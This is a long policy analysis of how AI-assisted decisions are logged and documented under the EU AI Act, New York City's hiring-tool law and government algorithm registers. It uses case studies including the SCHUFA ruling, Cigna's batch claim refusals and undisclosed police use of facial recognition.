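The technical documentation is kept on a different schedule, for ten years from when the system goes on the market. It describes the system's general logic and main design choices, and includes signed reports of the tests before release. Smaller companies may supply it in a simplified form, using a European Commission template.

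### Effects, humans and types of organisation

The effect of a decision matters most in Article 86. The article applies when a deployer uses the output of a system on the list to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must, on request, give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes critical infrastructure.

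This right depends on the field in which the system is used as well as the decision's effect, so the family with the frozen account could not rely on the credit entry to claim it. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation and adds no duty to keep records. Someone who asks nine months after a decision is still entitled to an explanation, even though the deployer may have lawfully deleted the log after six months.

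A deployer that identifies a serious incident must also report it immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The duty begins only once the deployer has identified the incident, so a deployer may never report discrimination by a hiring tool if nobody has the records that would reveal the pattern.

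The absence of a human matters more in EU data protection law than in the AI Act. Cobbe, Lee and Singh pointed out that data protection law reserves its higher standards for decisions that software makes alone, although the EU's Court of Justice made those standards harder for lenders to avoid in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. The AI Act's list makes no such distinction. Under the act, organisations must tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system whether the software makes decisions about them or only assists. The bank therefore can't avoid the logging rules by having a loan officer sign the refusal. Human involvement adds to the record in biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who checked the match.

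Where an organisation must keep its AI logs can depend on what type of organisation it is. A bank, for example, must keep them as part of the documentation required by financial services law, so it must check that law for the retention period. The bank from the first section could not justify deleting its scoring logs after six months by citing the AI Act's minimum alone.

Financial firms also have a logging duty that does not depend on the AI Act. Springlex's *Article 12 Logging* requires each firm, as part of its safeguards against intrusions and data misuse, to identify the events to log, set a retention period and record enough detail to detect anomalous activity. Such a log would help to trace a hacker who changed a score, but it is less likely to help with a bad score that the firm's own software produced in normal operation.

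Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most listed systems. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, how often the body will use the system, the risks, the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints. Private companies have the same duty if they provide public services, score credit, or price life or health insurance. An ordinary private employer with a CV filter does not, but it must tell its workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. EU data protection law separately requires some organisations to assess data protection risks, and the AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's information in that assessment. All these documents describe the system rather than individual decisions.

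### Start dates and existing systems

None of the logging articles applies yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the lawmakers' reasons, attributes the unexpectedly heavy compliance burden to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

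The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. Under Article 111, the act applies to a high-risk system on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a provider releases a CV filter in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, its private customers need never keep a log under the act, but private customers of a rival that releases a similar filter in January 2028 must keep one from the start.

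Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The deadline for certain large EU information systems is 31 December 2030. If a benefits office and a private employer both bought software in 2026, only the benefits office would have a fixed date for meeting the logging rules.

The postponement covers only part of the act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, the duties to monitor products after release and report serious incidents have applied since 2 August 2026 to many regulated products that contain AI. On that reading, a manufacturer may have to report incidents two years before it has to build in the logs that would help explain them. The right to an explanation also applies from the earlier date. But the exemption in Article 111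 applies to the whole act, so on its wording few people can use that right against systems already in service.

### A standard still in draft

Article 12 names so few fields that engineers need technical standards to know what to log. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one published in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The standard on logging is still in development.

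CEN, one of the EU's standards bodies, sent the draft European standard, *prEN 18229-1*, to its national members for comment on 28 May 2026 and gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. The draft builds on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard as the technical foundation and the European one as connecting it to the AI Act. In June, the international text had reached its final draft, but neither standard was finished.

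The European draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct, from automatic logs, how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition does not mention the person affected or the deployer who owes that person an explanation. A credit model could meet this definition even if the reason for a particular refusal remained unclear.

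The draft could, however, close much of the gap left by the six-month minimum retention period. It requires providers to examine hazardous situations their system might create. If any of these could cause irreversible harm, providers must keep logs "until the harm can be identified" and attributed. The draft's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even when the person affected does not know about it. If software ranks a job applicant too low for anyone to read her application, and she never learns of it, the provider might have to keep the logs for much longer than six months.

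The rule depends on the provider accepting that the harm is irreversible, and a provider could argue that a rejected applicant can always apply elsewhere. The draft is also written mainly for providers, so a deployer with its own copy of the logs might still follow the six-month minimum.

The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, so a missing human check is itself something to record. Recording it would resolve the ambiguity of a missing approval, described earlier.

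According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by a German engineering association, the 2025 draft of the international standard covers normal operation, automated monitoring and human interventions. Much of what it lists concerns faults: error codes, their severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery. A bank that followed it would have had to log the credit bureau's connection failure that evening and the switch to the fallback. A harsh refusal from a model that worked as designed would receive less attention, because nothing in it looks like an error. Researchers found the same focus on errors in developers' own log statements.

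The draft sets no fixed format for logs and advises long-term storage only for those that organisations need for regulatory or legal purposes. Engineers who follow it therefore need a lawyer to tell them how long to keep logs, and the lawyer has to interpret a statute that requires an "appropriate" period.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final formal vote if the consultation has a positive result. The committee then addresses the comments in the next version. If it uses this measure for the draft European logging standard, companies could build their systems to a text with known, uncorrected weaknesses.

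### Three decisions under these rules

Three examples illustrate the effect of the triggers: a CV filter, an agent that closes customer complaints, and an AI system that advises a board on closing a factory. The examples assume that each system is new, so the exemption for existing systems does not apply, and that the date is after December 2027.

The list clearly covers the CV filter, since it includes software to "analyse and filter job applications". Unless the provider has concluded that its product is not high-risk, the filter must be able to keep a log, and the employer must tell applicants about its use. Whoever controls the log must keep it for at least six months. The log might not contain an applicant's rank, because Article 12 does not explicitly require it.

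A slow hiring process also leaves applicants less time to have a decision checked before the log is deleted. Suppose the filter ranks an applicant 212th on 10 January, and the employer deletes the log on 10 July. The website lists her as "under consideration" until the employer fills the post in August, so she learns that she was unsuccessful a month after the log was deleted. Even if she had heard in March, she would have had only four months to suspect the software, find advice and ask for an explanation.

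An online furniture shop's AI complaints agent reads a customer's complaint about a €4,000 kitchen, decides that the guarantee does not cover the damage and closes the case without involving anyone. Annex III of the AI Act does not list customer service, so the Act requires no log and Article 86 gives the customer no right to an explanation. The customer might invoke data protection law because software made the decision alone, but would first have to show that losing the claim had a sufficiently serious effect. The shop may well keep the correspondence for commercial reasons, but it could also record only that the case was closed.

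The result changes if a public benefits office uses the same agent to decide whether families must repay money, because the list of high-risk uses includes software that evaluates eligibility for essential public benefits or reclaims them. The office would need logs, a rights assessment and an entry in the EU's register of high-risk systems. These requirements depend on the field in which the software is used, not the amount at stake, so they would apply even to a €40 repayment.

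The third system compares a manufacturer's five factories by cost, demand and transport, and recommends closing the one with 600 workers. The board agrees. The employment entry covers software intended to make decisions about the "termination of work-related contractual relationships", and a union could argue that closing the factory terminates 600 of them. But the system's intended purpose is to compare sites, and it may contain no data on individual workers, so the company would have a strong case that the act does not apply. Board minutes might record the vote without showing which forecasts the software used or how close the next-ranked factory came to being recommended for closure.

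If the company later uses AI to choose 20 of the 600 workers to transfer to another site, that system is probably on the list because it evaluates individuals for employment. The law would then require a log for that choice, but probably not for the recommendation that led to the other 580 losing their jobs.

These cases partly support the worry that more consequential decisions have weaker records. The AI Act does require logs for many decisions with serious effects, including those about job applications, credit scores and benefits. It doesn't cover large decisions about sites or strategy that have no obvious individual subject, or serious decisions about individuals in fields that aren't on its list. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs is also the same whether victims find out about a decision at once or much later.

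### A duty to explain without the evidence

Even where the law requires a record, the organisation that has to explain the decision may not hold it. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article by Jankov and Piernot for the privacy association IAPP, describes AI-assisted decisions as the product of a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people, often controlled by different organisations. Companies that connect an outside AI service to their own software often log the service's inputs and outputs, but they may not log the version of the model, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that turned its output into a result.

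An employer using the CV filter might rent the software from a provider, which sends each CV to a language model run by a third company. The employer sees a ranked list, while the provider holds the instructions to the model and the formula that converts its answers into ranks. The model company may be the only one that knows whether the model was updated between one applicant and the next. Jankov and Piernot note that a system that passed its tests in spring may behave differently in autumn.

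Article 86 places the duty to explain a decision on the deployer, so the applicant can demand an explanation only from the employer. The employer must keep only the logs under its control, so if all the logs are on the provider's servers, it may comply fully without keeping any. The provider must keep those logs, but Article 21 requires it to give access to a competent authority on a reasoned request and does not mention customers or applicants.

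The employer receives the instructions for use, which must explain the system's limitations and, where applicable, help the employer interpret its output. The employer could use them to tell the applicant that the filter compares experience with the job description, but they would not show that the filter had misread her eight years of experience as eight months.

Article 25 of the act requires a provider and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. It exempts suppliers who publish free and open-source tools, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The articles on high-risk systems don't require a similar contract between the provider and the deployer. A careful employer could negotiate one that gives it a copy of the log for each applicant and notice of every model change, but a small firm that buys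 a standard subscription is unlikely to get such terms.

The applicant can also complain to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the act. The authority can demand the logs from the provider and require the employer to cooperate. But it would have to demand the logs before the provider deletes them, and the act sets no special period for keeping them after a complaint.

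A company that adapts a general AI agent to a high-risk purpose becomes the system's provider under Article 25 of the EU AI Act. For example, an employer becomes the provider if it takes an agent sold for office work and instructs it to screen job applicants. The employer must then produce the technical documentation and ensure that the system keeps proper logs, although it did not build the model and cannot inspect it.

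The original supplier would normally have to give the employer documentation, information about known faults and technical access. It does not have to if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of service could be enough. The employer would then have to explain the software to regulators and applicants without any right under Article 25 to the supplier's documents.

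## Who judges whether a system falls under the rules

Most rules on AI records begin with self-classification, in which the organisation that would have to keep the logs, pay for the audit or fill in the register decides whether the rules cover its system. For example, an employer that turns a general office agent into a CV filter takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act, but no official notifies it, so it has to recognise for itself that the act applies.

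It makes sense to let organisations judge their own systems, because a regulator can't inspect every product before it goes on sale, and the people who built or bought a system usually know best what it does. Taxpayers likewise declare their own income, but the tax office also receives wage figures from employers and interest figures from banks, so it can find people who declare too little. Regulators often have no such second source for AI systems.

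### The exemption in Article 6

A use on the AI Act's high-risk list does not automatically make a system high-risk. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption applies where the provider intends the system to do any one of the following:

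- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a human has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- carry out a preparatory task for an assessment of the kind on the list

The wording leaves some doubt about whether meeting one of these conditions is enough or whether the provider must also show that the risk is low. All four depend on what the provider intends, and under the act, the evidence of that intention comes from the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore writes much of the evidence used to classify its system.

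A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption never applies to it. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their finances or performance at work. The bank's scoring model does this, so its provider could not claim the exemption even if loan officers overruled the score every day. A filter that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job would also be very hard to exempt.

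Clerical software is harder to classify. Suppose a program copies each CV into a table, with columns for qualifications and years of experience, and a recruiter sorts the table. The provider could reasonably call this a preparatory task, since copying a number doesn't evaluate anyone. But if the program enters eight years of experience as eight months, the applicant drops to the bottom of the table and nobody opens her CV. The program has then decisively influenced the outcome, but the provider would learn this only from records of such errors, which the exemption frees it from keeping.

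For AI built into products such as lifts, the lawmakers added a safeguard based on effects. A component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, whatever purpose the manufacturer gives it. Listed uses such as hiring and credit have no equivalent rule apart from the one on profiling.

### What each conclusion leaves on file

A provider can reach three conclusions about software that is not part of a regulated product, and they leave very different amounts of paper.

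| The provider's conclusion | Written assessment | Entry in the EU database | Logs, and explanations on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The use is on the list and the system is high-risk | Full technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| The use is on the list but the system is exempt | Yes, for authorities that ask | Yes, a shorter one | No |
| The use is not on the list | None required | No | No |

A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register itself and the system, and give the assessment to a national authority on request. The provider need not write anything down if it decides that its product is not on the list, for example because it is a scheduling assistant rather than a recruitment tool. A provider that wants to avoid scrutiny would therefore do better to argue that its product is off the list than to claim the exemption.

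The 2026 amendment shortened the registration entries for exempt systems. The European Commission's original proposal, as summarised on IPEX, a platform where EU parliaments exchange documents, aimed to reduce the burden of registering these systems. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps registration, describing it as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but deletes two items from the form: the short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt, and the list of countries where the system is available.

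An entry for the CV program would now give the provider's contact details, the product's name and purpose, whether it is still on sale, and the condition the provider relies on, such as "preparatory task". Readers can see which exemption the provider claimed but not its reasoning. The provider must still write the full assessment, so leaving out a summary of a few sentences saves it little work. Some providers would no doubt have filled the summary with stock phrases, but an authority can use even those to decide where to look first.

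The database also has less information about who uses a system, because only public bodies and those acting for them have to register their use of a high-risk system. A job applicant therefore can't look up which private employers use a particular filter. If the provider has claimed the exemption, public bodies don't have to register their use either.

Entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. These entries are also shorter. For an exempt police system, the form omits even the condition the provider relied on, so an official sees a name, a purpose and a status.

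Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the provider wrongly claimed the exemption, and it can order the provider to comply. The provider faces a fine under this article only if it misses the deadline to comply or misclassified the system to avoid the rules. To prove that the misclassification was deliberate, the authority would probably rely a good deal on the provider's own assessment.

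Article 6 does not yet apply to the listed uses, so nobody knows how often providers will claim the exemption or how often those claims will be correct. New York City has run a comparable arrangement since July 2023, and there is evidence on its results.

### How an employer can leave New York's hiring law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, mainly using the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool recommends 50% of white applicants, the most selected group, and 30% of Black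 applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. The employer must publish the ratio, but the law sets no minimum.

The duties apply only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software meets this test under the city's rules in three cases: the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

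Employers can easily avoid the test about weight. Suppose two employers use the same software and reject anyone who averages below 60 points. The first gives the software's score a weight of 40% and the interview and written test 30% each, so the law covers it. The second gives each a third, so the law doesn't cover it, because the software's score counts no more than the other two. An applicant with 70 points in the interview, 70 in the written test and 20 from the software averages 50 at the first employer and 53 at the second. Both reject her, and both would have accepted her if the software had also given her 70.

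Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Null Compliance* that whether identical models are covered depends on how each employer describes its own procedures. Job applicants can't see the weights, and some employers may never have written them down. The law gives nobody a formal way to challenge the employer's conclusion.

### Why silence is not a breach

Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance from outside. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, including 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 employers with a vacancy in New York at the time. Most of the sample came from employers that had hired graduates of a single university, so it overrepresents professional jobs.

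The researchers do not conclude that about 95% of the employers broke the law, because an employer's silence has at least seven possible explanations. The employer may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is not covered. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit and be withholding it as the lesser legal risk. It may have told applicants by email or post, or have published everything on a page that the students did not find. Some of these are breaches and others are lawful, but an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

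A compliance rate is the number of employers that published an audit divided by the number that should have. Eighteen audits would mean 60% compliance if 30 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 6% if 300 did. The study's data don't show how many did, and no other published source could have supplied the number.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and another said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The replies come from a small, self-selected group, but they suggest that employers often use their discretion to place themselves outside the law. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes that discretion as "unfettered" and cites a separate count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months.

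Nearly all the published audit results showed impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which US regulators tend to suspect discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse figures may have decided that their tools were not covered, in which case the public audits make such tools look fairer overall than they are.

### An audit of the enforcer

Two years later the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper, though several may concern the same company.

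The result is weak evidence about employers that published nothing. Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies the department checked were already known to have published audits. The Comptroller acknowledges in a press release, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department had particular trouble finding breaches where employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

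Complaints from applicants could have been the second source, but they rarely reached the department. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls were misdirected, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and an employer that considers itself outside the law will not have told them.

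The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance given how it looked for it. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to research why it received so few complaints and to set up a process for finding breaches without them, the two steps most likely to reach silent employers. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the auditors found. The department cited limited resources.

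Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

### Choices inside a published audit

Even an employer that accepts its duties under the law depends on how the auditor groups the data. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and how they played determined whether the software recommended them.

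Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That gives an impact ratio of 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. The vendor's earlier analysis had also found nothing to prompt scrutiny. The researchers then calculated the ratio for each position, as US guidelines require. Among positions with enough data, 10.62% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 that chance was unlikely to explain. These positions received 25.87% of applications from Black applicants.

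The data show how much can be lost in a pooled figure, but they end before New York's law took effect, so they are not evidence that any published audit there is misleading. Bommasani and colleagues could break the figure down only because the vendor had kept the score and the position for each application, and no one could have repeated the work from the published summary alone.

### Governments that count their own systems

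Public bodies face the same choice when they fill in public registers. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published one of the few comparisons of a register with the systems in use. *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* covers 433 AI systems that 70 government organisations said they were using or testing, or had used. Only 5% of these appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register.

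The organisations said they had not weighed the benefits of more than half of their systems against the risks. They classed most of their systems as "minimal risk". Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, saw a problem in letting organisations classify their own systems, because they have a reason to choose the lowest class, which brings the fewest requirements. The court did not report how many systems, if any, were in the wrong class.

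The organisations themselves reported the figure of 433. If an agency did not regard its fraud model as AI, or its head office did not know that a regional team had bought one, the system would be missing from both the register and the court's list. The true share of systems that are registered may be lower than 5%.

A year later, in a letter of August 2025, the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that registration was still too slow and that high-risk uses lacked adequate oversight as a result. PONT Data&Privacy summarises the letter in *Room letter with cabinet response to report AI and Algorithm Risks Netherlands* (2025).

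New York City's agencies also report their own AI tools. An earlier audit by the State Comptroller found that they were using AI without standard rules for responsible use, according to City & State (2023), a magazine on New York politics. When the Comptroller's office returned to the subject in 2026, the city still relied on agencies to report what they used (City & State, 2026). A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report, in March, listed a record number of tools. Agencies could have become more candid, or they could have bought more software.

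An audit of New York State agencies found a clearer case of an agency exempting its own system. According to Government Technology, the audit covered four agencies from January 2019 to November 2024. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports that one of them, the Department of Motor Vehicles, had exempted its facial recognition from its own AI oversight. A false match could lead to someone losing their driving licence, and perhaps their job. The Comptroller's column on the audit, reposted as Public Personnel Law's *New York State needs better oversight* (2025), reports that another agency used voice recognition to confirm people's identities and had never tested its accuracy.

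National schemes elsewhere have similar limits. Canada's federal departments complete the impact questionnaire themselves, so a department that underestimates a system's effects faces less scrutiny. US federal agencies list their own AI uses each year, but the Office of Management and Budget's 2025 instructions did not require a list from the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Departments can withhold a record on national security grounds, and publishing is voluntary for local police forces.

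### Are the missing entries the consequential ones?

If a register contains only 5% of a government's systems, that figure does not show which systems are missing. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that about two-thirds of the Dutch systems served mainly internal purposes, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses, so leaving those out of a public register would matter to few people.

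The published totals don't show how many of the systems that mattered most, those directly affecting the public, were registered. About 22 of the 433 systems, or five per cent, were on the register. Of the 433, 167 were still experiments and 141 had been abandoned, which leaves at most 125 in regular use. If a third of those affected the public directly, there were about 42 such systems. The register would have covered just over half of them if all 22 registered systems were in this group, and none if all 22 were transcription tools.

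A conscientious agency with little time would register its benefits model before its transcription software, and official pressure to register has also focused on high-risk uses. Both are reasons to expect consequential systems to be over-represented in registers. The worry is that they are under-represented, and the incentive Irrgang described does push in that direction, because it is strongest for systems that would attract the most duties. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

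Studies of New York's hiring law also can't show whether organisations document consequential decisions differently from routine ones, because every tool the law covers affects who gets a job. They do show that a law aimed at consequential decisions produced few public records.

The evidence is firmer for policing and national security, where lawmakers themselves removed register entries from public view or never required them. They often had defensible reasons, since a public description of a surveillance tool may help people evade it. But the omission is systematic, and it covers some of the most serious decisions that governments make with AI, including ones that can deprive people of their liberty. A police force may still keep excellent internal logs of a system that the public cannot look up in a register.

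Every entry in a register has equal weight, whether it describes a model that assesses two million benefit claims a year or a tool that one team uses on twenty planning applications.

Weighting each entry by its risk can still mislead, because the risk labels usually come from the same organisations that register the systems. Suppose a government has 100 systems, ten of which have serious effects. The agencies label four of the ten high-risk, register those four, and class the other six as minimal. A researcher who relied on the labels would find that every high-risk system was in the register, when the true figure is 40%. Classing the six as minimal removed them from both the register and the researcher's calculation.

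A better test would sample systems from records that the agencies did not compile for this purpose, such as purchase contracts or supplier invoices. People who did not know which systems were registered would then rate each system's effects. The ratings would not depend on an agency's opinion of its own systems, but the sample would still miss software written by the agency's own staff.

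## Decisions a person signs after advice from AI

Even a complete register of AI systems would not show how much a system influenced a particular decision. A person usually signs the most serious decisions, such as an arrest, a cancelled grant or a refusal to pay for treatment, and the file then records that person as the decision-maker. A rule that covers only automated decisions doesn't apply to these cases, and a log of what software did by itself may contain nothing about them.

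A search of the bank's files for automated refusals would miss the refused loan, because a loan officer signed the letter. The applicant gets the same letter however the officer reached the decision. She may have read the application, weighed the score of 58 against fifteen years of steady work, and still refused, which would be a decision made with advice from AI. But if she clicked "confirm" on a list of forty names without opening any of them, her approval was nominal and the software in effect made the decision.

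### Telling a decision from a nominal approval

Four facts help to tell the two apart, if the bank records them.

| Recorded fact | Sign that the person decided | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What the person saw | The screen showed the application and the reasons for the score | People can open a page without reading it |
| Time spent | Long enough to read the file | An average hides the cases that got one second, and a page left open over lunch looks like careful reading |
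| Changes made | The person corrected a figure or added a reason | Edits to the wording may leave the result as it was |
| How often the person rejected the advice | Some rejections, mostly where the advice was weak | Good advice needs few rejections |

The rejection rate is probably the most useful of these, but only over many cases. Suppose a model gives wrong advice 5% of the time. In 20 cases, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that all the advice was right, so an officer who rejected none of it may still have read every file. In 1,000 cases, the advice would be wrong in about 50, and an officer who rejected none of those either was not checking or could not see the errors from what was on her screen.

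A bank could get better evidence by asking the officer to enter her own view before the score appears. If she enters "approve", sees the score of 58 and changes her answer to "refuse", the record shows that the score changed her decision. This takes longer, so the bank might do it only for a sample of applications or for those near the cut-off. The other facts are easy to collect, since the software that displays the score can also log what the officer opened and clicked.

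### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has had to decide when advice is so influential that the law should treat it as the decision. Its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a woman, OQ, whom a lender had turned down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

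If SCHUFA was right, the stricter data protection rules for decisions that software makes alone did not cover its scores. The judges saw that this would leave a gap in protection, because OQ could not have got an explanation from either SCHUFA or the lender. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained it because lenders generally don't have the details.

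The judges held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Such scoring is unlawful unless a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The scoring company must also give the person meaningful information about the logic involved.

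This test depends on what lenders do in practice. Under New York's hiring law, by contrast, an employer can avoid the rules by formally giving the software's score no more weight than its other criteria.

But the ruling gives no percentage at which a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score. Suppose one lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score and another refuses 60. SCHUFA's score is very probably a decision when it goes to the first lender and perhaps only advice when it goes to the second, even though SCHUFA calculates it the same way for both. Anyone applying the test needs to know how many low-scoring applicants each lender accepted. The ruling does not require lenders to keep that count, and a scoring company won't have it unless lenders report it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the result depended heavily on the German court's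 description of lending practice.

It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to a bank with its own scoring model. The judges were worried about a three-sided arrangement in which one company knows the reasons and another refuses the loan, whereas this bank does both. The refused applicant could argue that the 58 points still determined the outcome, and the bank could reply that its loan officer was free to overrule the score. A record of how often she had done so would be the best evidence for either side. The CJEU left the German judges to decide whether German law gave SCHUFA a valid basis for its scoring.

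### A doctor's signature on 300,000 refusals

Many US states require a company doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews. Its PXDX system checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. The software marked claims that didn't match for refusal, and a doctor signed the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

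That comes to about 100 hours for all the doctors combined. One of them refused 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take roughly 40 hours at that speed. At two minutes a claim, it would have taken over 4,000 hours, enough to occupy about a dozen doctors full time for the two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It described PXDX as a way to pay for routine screenings faster, and pointed out that patients had already received their treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, which come from an internal spreadsheet.

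One of the refusals was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside reviewer then found that the test was justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX refusal. If that estimate was right, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals were never appealed.

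Nobody knows how many of those decisions were wrong. ProPublica reported in May 2023 that, according to a congressional committee, members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the US public scheme for older people) appealed about one in five refusals of treatment, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. But these figures are for requests for approval before treatment, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

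The case is better evidence about nominal approval than about AI, because PXDX is a list of accepted pairings that Cigna drew up more than a decade ago, although a modern model could easily take its place. Most of the refusals were for a few hundred dollars and could be reversed on appeal, so many were routine in the sense used here. The consequential decisions were those to add a test to the list. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test in 2014, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million. A company presentation included these figures and the expected "negative customer experience", so Cigna documented this decision rather well.

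It also tracked the doctors' speed, sending them a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. These scorecards turned out to be the best available evidence that the approvals were nominal, but a patient who received a signed letter had no way to know they existed.

Patients have since sued Cigna, arguing in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, that its doctors used PXDX to refuse thousands of claims without meaningful medical review. Hilton reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge rejected some of the patients' legal claims but let them amend their complaint. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), another filing, and the two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026. A second class action over PXDX is under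 way in Connecticut.

### Facial-recognition matches that police reports omit

Cigna sent its letters to the people concerned, but when police use facial recognition to find a suspect, the arrest report may not mention the software. MacMillan and Schaffer (2024) found in *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* that the police department in Coral Springs, Florida, instructs officers not to reveal the use of facial recognition in written reports. Departments in 15 states gave their newspaper, The Washington Post, records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in which they had used such software over four years. Arrest reports and interviews showed that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about its use.

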